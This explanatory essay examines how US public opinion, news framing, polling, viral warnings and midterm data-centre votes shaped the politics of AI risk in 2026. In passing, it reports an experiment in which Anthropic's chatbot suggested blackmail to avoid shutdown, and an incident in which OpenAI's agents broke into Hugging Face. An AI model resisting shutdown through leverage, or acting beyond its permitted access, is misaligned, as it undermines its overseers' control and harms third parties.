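On Sunday 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay on slowing AI development, leading Republicans opposed a slowdown but were open to some safety measures. TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* reports that Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned that an emergency moratorium would let China overtake the United States. He also invited AI companies to meet lawmakers and work out the right balance. Trump told CBS News that guardrails were possible, but that "negative forces" were bringing up dangers that wouldn't happen.

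Trump went much further in a series of social media posts on Monday, calling the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He suggested that the people who wanted guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he called a hoax too. He wrote that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

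Trump linked warnings about AI to controversies his supporters already knew. He compared the warnings to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments (Stan, 2026, *‘I am the Hoax Buster’*). Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reported that he also accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and described his posts as translating a long and complex debate into "partisan grammar". Basu noted that some of Trump's allies in Silicon Valley were already calling the panic manufactured. David Sacks had spoken of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

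In Zaller's terms, such a list gives Republicans the information they need to resist. Someone with no view on AI risk may have a firm view on the impeachments, and can now connect the two. But some of the people giving the warnings ran the companies Trump was defending, which made the warnings harder for him to dismiss. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant the question as a reason for suspicion, but a company's request is usually better evidence of sincerity when it would cost the company a great deal.

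On Tuesday, Johnson explained to reporters what the president had meant. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes him as saying that the media creates a catastrophe and everyone predicts that "we're all … going to be dead in 10 years". In Johnson's account, the hoax was that prediction. Trump's own wording was much broader, covering "all other things bad". A Republican who accepts Johnson's reading can still believe that AI systems break into computers and still want Congress to act. Trump's explanation of his "new hoax" remark in 2020 also narrowed the word's meaning to something easier to defend.

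Neither man denied that AI was advancing, and Trump called AI and data centres the greatest economic engine in history. His followers could accept his cue and still recognise a jump in what AI can do.

### The polls around the posts

Several pollsters asked about AI that month. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covers a Politico survey from 13 to 15 September, which grouped respondents by their 2024 vote. *Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a survey by the Economist and YouGov from 18 to 21 September. AP-NORC ran its survey in late September, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an Ipsos survey for ABC News and the Washington Post from 9 to 13 October. The table adds Annenberg's summer survey for comparison.

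| When | Source | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–July | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has regulated AI too little | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| 13–15 September | The Blaze | Pause AI development | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| 15–16 September | *Trump and AI* | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| 18–21 September | YouGov | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
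| 24–28 September | AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| 9–13 October | The Pulse of NH | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| 9–13 October | The Pulse of NH | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| 9–13 October | The Pulse of NH | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | 26 |

The gap depends heavily on the question. It was 7 points in one survey and 24 in another that began two days later, too soon for Republican opinion to have changed that much. Even surveys by the same company can give different impressions. YouGov also ran a survey for CBS News from 16 to 18 September, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that views on AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship".

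These surveys don't establish that the posts had any effect. To measure one, a pollster would have needed to ask the same people the same question shortly before and after 14 September. The closest comparison is on regulation, where the Republican share was 58% in Annenberg's summer survey and 54% in the other pollster's October survey. But the two pollsters worded the question differently, and Annenberg surveyed only about 500 Republicans, so chance alone could produce a 4-point difference.

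Even two perfectly matched surveys would leave other explanations. Democrats were already more worried about AI than Republicans by June, and Amodei's essay and much other AI news came out the same week. Trump was also losing support among his own voters. Strength In Numbers' *Poll* (2026) put his net approval among Republicans (the share who approve minus the share who disapprove) at +54 in August and +43 in September. He may have had less influence by then than when Barber and Pope ran their experiment.

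Many Republicans had no opinion that the cue could change. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of them approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were not sure. Asked whether he put innovation or safety first, 28% of Republicans said safety. A day or two after the posts, many of his supporters had either missed his position or did not think it put safety second.

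The October survey found firmer views. Among Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement, 80% approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. Factors other than the cue may explain these results. Almost none of the Republicans surveyed declined to give an opinion, so the question itself may have pushed undecided people to pick a side. MAGA Republicans also tend to approve of whatever Trump does.

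A cue that a leader repeats for years may have much more effect. In an April 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 82% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats agreed that non-citizens cast large numbers of fraudulent ballots, according to The Straits Times' *Trump's election fraud claims spread distrust before midterms*. Audits and academic research have found that such fraud is extremely rare. Kelly Rader, a researcher at the States United Democracy Center, said that Republicans were listening to leaders they trusted. The 64-point gap between the parties is more than twice as wide as any in the table on AI, but a single poll can't show how much of it Trump caused.

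### Where the parties agree

Large majorities of Democrats and Republicans agree that the government should ensure people stay in control of AI and should protect workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an AP report on the AP-NORC survey. They differ more on other goals, with Republicans more likely to stress economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats more likely to stress the environment. Only about half of each party's supporters think their own party is better equipped to handle AI.

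The two parties also agree about AI in election campaigns. In Scripps News' *40% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (2026), 77% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted rules on its use in politics. Republican voters supported these limits even though their own side used AI more. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified at least 164 political ads made with AI, 80% of them from Republicans or Republican-leaning groups. After the election, a poll in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey found more than 75% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats concerned about misleading AI content, according to WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026).

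Some leaders also cross party lines. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large conservative audience, signed a public statement in October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Bernie Sanders, who agrees with Bannon on little else, wants to ban it by law. A Republican who follows politics closely therefore hears conflicting messages from their own side. In Zaller's model, that makes it harder for them to reject a warning about AI just because of who usually gives it.

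This could change if the issue becomes associated with one party. If Merkley and Stecula are right about public opinion on climate change, a campaign for AI legislation led mostly by Democrats could turn Republican voters against it, even if Trump never mentioned AI again. Those voters would have less reason to see a bill to keep AI under human control as a Democratic cause if it had Republican sponsors from the start.

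## What news coverage and social media select

Voters learn most of what they know about AI, and hear their party's leaders, through news reports and social media. Editors and recommendation algorithms pass on only a small part of what happens. This selection can affect what people think about (agenda-setting) and how they think about it (framing). A newspaper that puts AI on its front page ten days in a row sets the agenda even if half the stories are favourable.

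The communication scholars Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named agenda-setting in a 1972 paper. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the main issues in the 1968 presidential campaign, and the voters' ranking of the issues almost perfectly matched how much news coverage each one received. Editors might have been covering what voters already cared about, so the political scientists Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder later ran experiments with altered television news. People who watched extra stories about a problem for a week usually rated it as more important afterward.

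### One event, three stories

In 1993 Robert Entman, another communication scholar, divided a frame into four parts: a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement and a recommended remedy. The table shows these parts in three framings of the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The framings are invented, but all fit the known facts.

| Part of the frame | Race with China | Safety failure | Company story |
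|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI can now break into real companies, and China may soon have systems as good | A developer lost control of its own agents | OpenAI embarrassed itself and harmed another firm |
| Cause | Competition between states | Weak containment of systems that nobody fully understands | Careless engineers and a rushed test |
| Judgement | Falling behind would be irresponsible | Running such tests without better safeguards was reckless | OpenAI's managers are to blame |
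| Remedy | Build faster and secure American networks | Independent testing and mandatory incident reports | Compensation, and new procedures at OpenAI |

Few stories spell out all four parts. A headline that calls the break-in an "escape" suggests the cause, but readers have to work out the remedy themselves. Someone who sees only the company story could follow it for weeks without thinking that Congress should act.

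### What outlets cover

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, examined which AI risks the news covers. They collected 31,252 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in six countries. They used the language model GPT-4o to pick out 12,385 articles that described harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories. The model's labels agreed well with the researchers' own on a sample of 300 harms.

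News outlets in different countries emphasized different AI risks. Socioeconomic and environmental harms, such as rising inequality, appeared in 44.6% of South African articles, 37.3% of American ones and 25.1% of Israeli ones. British outlets wrote most about malicious use, which appeared in 38.0% of their articles and 31.1% of American ones. About 20% of American articles covered failures and dangerous capabilities of the AI systems themselves, the category that includes loss of control.

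Within the United States, right-leaning outlets covered malicious use (43.1%) and discrimination (36.1%) more than any other group did, but they often described different harms. Their examples included chatbots that favour left-wing sources, while left-leaning outlets described a pregnant woman's wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error. In coverage of AI system failures, right-leaning examples concerned extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones concerned chatbots with crude safeguards. Conservative readers may therefore have read about extinction risk in their own media long before Trump called it a hoax, though this inference rests on a few examples from a group of only about 460 articles.

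Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so their sample leans towards free outlets. They also didn't survey readers, so they can't tell from article counts whether an outlet that writes constantly about censorship by AI is creating its readers' worry or catering to one they already had.

Coverage also depends on whom journalists quote. In *An industry-led debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. This gives companies influence over the agenda, because even a critical article about a product launch draws attention to the product. But the study predates ChatGPT by four years, and it can't show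 whether readers believed the industry sources.

To study how people make sense of AI, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, grouped the vocabulary of 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts into topics. They also used the topics in 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. News articles dealt relatively more with components such as smart home devices, and tweets more with social issues such as European law. Three debates recurred in the material: whether engineers design AI systems or the systems' abilities emerge from scale, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow down or speed up its development.

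Even these professionals struggled to keep up. One, who worked on AI policy, said in 2023 that he was having "a little bit of difficulty thinking beyond the weekend". If specialists feel this way, it is unsurprising that many other people fall back on a familiar frame. However, the interviewees were volunteers whom Anthis and colleagues found through LinkedIn events, not a sample of the public, and the tweets end in April 2023. The study identifies the frames people used but doesn't measure which ones changed anyone's mind.

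### Experiments with frames

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that the warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. All were in the United States except 1,500 British participants in the second experiment. Some read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms, such as bias, and others about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

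The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They had no consistent effect on concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people rated AI as more capable of causing those harms after reading about extinction. In the second, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference would support the critics, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and the third experiment didn't reproduce it. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

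These findings are evidence against distraction in individual readers, who can easily worry about two things at once. Institutions are more constrained, since a Senate committee that holds its one AI hearing of the month on extinction can't hold it on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

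A frame can also raise concern without leading people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and have no personal experience of such danger. They draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland, in which 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

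They then tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. On average, messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Existential risk ranked last of the six themes overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method measures relative appeal, so it can't show that a message about jobs would lead anyone to call a senator. In focus groups, people rarely connected the threat to their jobs with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and campaign organisations, so a replication by researchers without such ties would be valuable.

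Legislators may respond to frames differently from the public. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), a think tank helped send emails about AI policy to more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the rest only described the organisation. One story was about the arrest of Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly identified with facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*). Stories got 34% more engagement than the descriptions alone, and expert information got 28% more, but the difference between stories and expert information was too small to show which worked better. Ethical and economic frames worked equally well in both parties.

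The experiment counted clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar, as "engagement", so it shows what gets a legislator's attention but not what changes votes. *Is technology governance changing* (2024) found that the public influenced policymakers' attention to AI only when it discussed the economic side, so equal interest in the emails doesn't mean that every kind of public discussion moves policy.

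### Paying for attention

Some AI safety groups pay video creators to cover the risk of human extinction from AI. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the popular series SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supports experienced creators for eight weeks, provided 60% of their output in that time is about AI's effects on society.

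Videos get more views when they feature the most frightening detail. Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which Anthropic's chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down, but the video flopped. After he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, it reached 10 million views. Like much of the British press in 2018, Spartz used an AI company as his source.

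On the other side, Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with Trump have backed super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, while the Future of Life Institute's media budget is $1.2 million a year. The super PACs call the safety groups "doomers" and accuse them of promoting rules that favour Anthropic.

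Paid content can reach many people without persuading them. Hank Green, who presented ControlAI's message on SciShow, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

### How a warning feeds on itself

One unpaid post in September 2026 reached far more people than any sponsored video has. One explanation for such bursts of attention is the availability cascade, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in 1999. In a cascade, people find a belief about a risk more plausible the more often they hear it, so more people repeat it.

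1. A vivid event or claim makes a danger easy to imagine. People tend to judge a danger as likelier when examples come readily to mind, a habit that psychologists call the availability heuristic.
2. Some people talk about it, and others who know little take the talk as evidence.
3. As agreement becomes visible, some people join in to win approval, and doubters keep quiet to avoid disapproval.
4. Journalists and politicians respond to the talk. Their stories and speeches supply more examples, and the cycle begins again.

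One of their cases was Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In February 1989, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* called it a cancer risk to children. Frightened parents stopped buying apples, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar from sale that June, while scientists still disagreed about the size of the risk.

A large crowd's agreement may rest on very little evidence, as a simple model shows. Suppose that people judge a warning one after another, each makes a private check that is right 70% of the time, and everyone hears the earlier verdicts. If the first two people both call the warning true, a third person whose own check suggests it is false is outnumbered and reasonably agrees with them. The fourth does the same, because the third person's verdict added no information. When the first two agree, there is about a 16% chance that both are wrong (0.09 ÷ 0.58), and that chance stays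 the same even if a hundred million people repeat their verdict.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In the thread, which The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes at length, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" within the decade. He insisted that this was not a marketing stunt. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had quit two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested.

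The thread had over 115 million views within a day or so and 169 million by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) described an earlier view count as 100 million people, but X can count the same person more than once. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's warning with earlier ones, several of which came from much better-known people.

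| Date | Warning | Reported views on X |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, later a Nobel laureate, leaves Google to speak freely about AI risk | None given |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI over its safety culture | 6.1 million |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic's safeguards team | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies ask the US government to support tools for pacing development | None given |
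| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | 169 million in five days |

Coxon's colleagues helped spread the message. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. AI researchers and executives often argue about news on X before other media cover it, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026). Other media covered this story within a day. By Wednesday afternoon, several Democrats in Congress had responded, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risks "dangerous and frightening", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Amodei later said he agreed with Coxon much more than he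 disagreed.

Lichtenberg offers two explanations. One is that the audience had changed. When Hinton spoke, five months after ChatGPT's release, data centres were not yet a political issue. By September 2026, polls found that at least 71% of respondents opposed having one in their area. The other explanation is a cascade, which chance timing or an early repost from the right account can set off. Lichtenberg names the people who endorsed Coxon but not the accounts that first carried the post beyond AI circles, so it is still a guess that the cascade started by accident.

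The comparison with Sharma favours the cascade explanation. Both researchers left the same company with a similar message seven months apart, yet Coxon's post drew over a hundred times as many views. Hubinger's reply fits less well because he knew Anthropic from the inside and, in the model's terms, made his own check instead of copying Coxon's. Most of the politicians who responded, however, could only react to what insiders told them.

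The response also came after a real event, the Hugging Face attack, which Coxon cited as a warning shot. Axios described Washington as already rattled by it. But the employees' letter followed the same incident in July and had far less effect, so the incident alone can't explain the response, though one person's story is also easier to share than a letter about policy. Anger over data centres explains less than it seems to, because many opponents object to higher electricity bills, and people can object to those without fearing extinction.

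Events probably made people more willing to listen, and copying probably explains much of the post's reach. Neither explanation makes the warning more likely to be true, so the 169 million views are not evidence for it, though Hubinger's agreement is some evidence. Researchers would need at least a record of who reposted whom to separate the effects of events and copying.

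## Concern, priority and pressure on lawmakers

How much a lawmaker risks by ignoring public concern about AI depends on the issue's salience, because the lawmaker loses votes only from people who would switch candidates over it. Suppose 70,000 of a district's 100,000 voters want limits on AI, but only 1% of them would switch candidates over it. A lawmaker who ignores them risks losing 700 votes. If 10% would switch, the lawmaker risks losing 7,000, which could decide a close race, although a poll would show 70% support in both cases.

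### High concern, low priority

In 2023, concern about AI was high in the US, but few people considered it a top priority. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of about 28 surveys, found that most people preferred slowing AI to accelerating it. In a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, 72% wanted to slow AI down and 12% wanted to speed it up. Support for slowing down was lower, at 33%, when a pollster also offered the option of continuing at around the same pace, which 39% chose. Under 1% of Americans named AI as the most important issue.

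AI still ranked low on this kind of question three years later. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters on 10–12 October to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Inflation came first with 22%. The published categories did not include AI, and only 2% of answers fell under "other". Some answers about losing work to AI may have been counted under "the economy", so the share naming AI could be above 2%.

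AI looks more important in polls that don't make respondents choose between issues. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which put it 11th of 16 issues. Respondents could call every issue very important. A Quinnipiac poll asked about AI alone, and nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). This result shows that most voters prefer stricter guardrails, but it doesn't measure how many would abandon a candidate they otherwise liked.

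Few senior congressional staffers expected AI to be a top issue for voters in the midterms. In Punchbowl News' spring survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% chose inflation and the cost of living as one of the three issues that would matter most to voters, and 6% chose AI or data centres.

### What changed as AI improved

Fear of losing control of AI has barely changed. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October 2026, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025 (CNA, *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*). A differently worded Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023 found that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. Meanwhile, the longest time horizon that METR had measured more than quadrupled between August 2025 and May 2026 alone.

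The flat series does not prove that people missed the change, because someone who already thought AI could endanger humanity would give the same answer again even if the danger now seemed closer. Answers to questions about how worried people are changed more. In December 2025, Fox News found 63% of registered voters extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. In September 2026, 39% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society, the highest share since the poll began asking in March (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). That was only 3 points higher than in August, so the latest rise could be due to chance.

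Workers also became more worried about their own jobs. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that people consistently worried more about AI's effect on employment in general than about their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of American workers feared technology could make their job obsolete, up 7 points in a year. These workers are still a minority, but people are more likely to vote because of a threat to their own pay than because of one to the labour market.

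### National polls in autumn 2026

The main national polls that autumn all found more support for caution than for speed.

| Dates | Poll and sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–18 September | CBS/YouGov, 2,051 adults (CBS News) | What should happen to AI development? | Slow it down; very few would stop it |
| 17–20 September | Reuters/Ipsos, 1,277 adults (The Straits Times) | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
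| 17–20 September | Same poll | Which matters more, safe and responsible development or staying ahead of the world? | Safety 73%, staying ahead 23% |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC, US adults (Los Angeles Times) | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| 30 September–5 October | Reuters/Ipsos, registered voters (CNA) | Does the Trump administration take AI risks seriously enough? | No 57% |
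| 30 September–5 October | Same poll | Does Congress? | No 54% |

In the Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to AI that managed the risks, even when the alternative was rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, which 2 in 10 preferred. More people support competing with China when they don't have to give up caution for it. CBS News found that most Americans thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, although they also wanted to slow development down. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half rated competing with China as highly important, while about 8 in 10 said the same of keeping AI under human control.

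Politicians on either side can therefore cite a majority. People can consistently want both to slow down and to stay ahead of China if China slows down too, or if the American lead is large enough. These polls don't isolate the effect of mentioning China, because their wording also differed in other ways. To measure that effect, a pollster would have to ask one sample the same question but leave out the reference to China for a random half.

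### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public attention to many domestic problems rises and falls in five stages.

1. *Pre-problem.* The problem exists and may alarm experts, but most people pay little attention.
2. *Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.* Dramatic events make the public notice, and leaders promise that society can solve the problem without painful changes.
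3. *Realising the cost of progress.* People learn that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices, often from those who benefit from the present arrangements.
4. *Gradual decline of intense interest.* Some people become discouraged, some avoid a threatening subject, and others get bored. Another issue is usually entering its second stage by then.
5. *Post-problem.* Attention settles at a low level with occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes from the second stage often survive.

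Downs thought an issue was likely to go through this cycle if most people suffered little from the problem, if its causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if the problem was not exciting enough to hold an audience. News competes with entertainment, so even a serious problem loses coverage once the story becomes repetitive.

AI was in the first stage before ChatGPT. The warnings of 2023 looked like an alarmed discovery, but public interest was not intense, since under 1% of people put AI first. By August 2025 interest seemed to be fading, and some officials took GPT-5's poor reception as a reason to stop worrying about AGI. A second, much stronger discovery followed in the summer of 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. The autumn's arguments over China and electricity bills belong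 to the third stage, and in early December it was still too soon to tell whether interest would decline again.

Downs's model fits AI badly in two respects. It explains why attention can change when the problem itself has hardly changed, but AI systems keep improving, and each jump or accident can start another discovery stage. Higher electricity bills also affect far more people than the small group he assumed would suffer. Because the model gives no durations, almost any rise and fall in attention fits it afterwards, and lawmakers cannot use it to predict how long they have. It does suggest that they should create lasting institutions while people are paying attention.

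### How a distant worry became a local one

Data centres were a part of the AI industry that people could see, hear and pay for. They use a lot of electricity, and WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that residents of several Ohio communities feared what they would have to cut from their budgets if bills kept rising. Others objected to the noise, the water use and officials' secrecy about projects.

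A proposed data centre has a specific site, needs a permit and depends on local officials whom residents can remove. People who fear that AI will escape human control have no comparable local official to vote out. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that voters in Piqua, Ohio, recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, after they had approved a Meta project. Nationally, Pew Research Center found that 61% of voters disliked leaders who supported data centres in their area, while 8% liked such leaders.

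Some campaigners think opposition to data centers reflects a wider fear of AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin (*Voters fiercely reject data centers*) that voters associate the buildings with being replaced by AI. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters said AI threatened American workers, compared with 73% for large corporations and 60% for illegal immigration.

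But few people said they opposed data centres because of AI itself. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% a general distrust of AI and the AI industry, and 10% utility costs.

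### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres and approved all except one in Harwood, North Dakota. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* attributes these figures to Ballotpedia and CNBC. Other trackers counted up to 47 measures. The measures included bans, temporary moratoriums, limits on energy use and advisory votes. Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, banned data centres with 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

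The near-unanimous result overstates national agreement, because campaigners are more likely to get a measure onto the ballot where opposition is already strong. But opposition was also high nationally, with 76% of voters in NBC's exit poll saying they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

The same exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a "crucial" (23%) or "major" (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. Voters could name several major factors, so this doesn't show that AI decided most votes. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. They also say the question was about data centres, while the Free Press Journal says it covered AI as well. If it covered both, the 56% includes both people angry about their electricity bills and people afraid of rogue AI agents.

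The ballot measures regulated land, power and water rather than AI capability directly. One in Kansas placed a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Angela Huffman, who campaigned for a ban in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, said she did not oppose AI. A town's ban would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, and a company barred from one place may build in another. Many such bans could slow AI progress by making computing power scarcer, but WVXU expects most Ohio projects that already have permits to go ahead.

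Views of AI still seem to affect whether people support local data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed them, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. But a fight over a local data centre could also turn people against AI. The votes are good evidence that politicians can oppose the AI industry without losing elections, but weak evidence that voters want any particular rule for frontier models.

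### Whether opinion moves policy

Political scientists disagree about how closely lawmakers follow public opinion. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro studied 357 significant shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. Policy did not change in about a third of the cases. When it did, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and more often if the shift was large and the issue salient.

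In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page took 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. The preferences of people on middle incomes predicted the outcome when considered alone, but their effect fell almost to zero once the statistical model included the preferences of affluent people and interest groups. When about 80% of the public wanted a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time.

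Critics replied that middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. Omar Bashir argued in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) that the model could therefore miss real influence by ordinary citizens. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals. The affluent side won 53% of those disputes and the middle-income side 47%.

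Gilens and Page replied that citizens have little power of their own if they get their way only when the affluent agree with them. The critics' figures weaken the claim that the rich nearly always win, but the status quo still has an advantage. Because of that advantage, 80% public support for AI safety can't be expected to produce legislation without further effort.

Page and Shapiro studied changes in opinion, whereas Gilens and Page studied levels of support. Fear of losing control of AI has been high but nearly constant, so lawmakers have seen no shift to respond to. Opposition to data centres grew quickly and became a campaign issue, which is closer to the conditions in which Page and Shapiro found that policy follows opinion. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a permitting bill with protections for electricity customers, according to Crowell & Moring's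 *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senators had introduced the bill in September, so the vote alone can't show that the election influenced them.

### Money from the AI industry

Most of the AI industry's spending on the midterms came from two networks of political committees. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules, while Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

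The super PAC Leading the Future planned from the start to run ads on subjects such as the economy and immigration, even if the ads never mentioned AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Its strategists evidently did not expect light AI regulation to win votes.

The networks' most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Later, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

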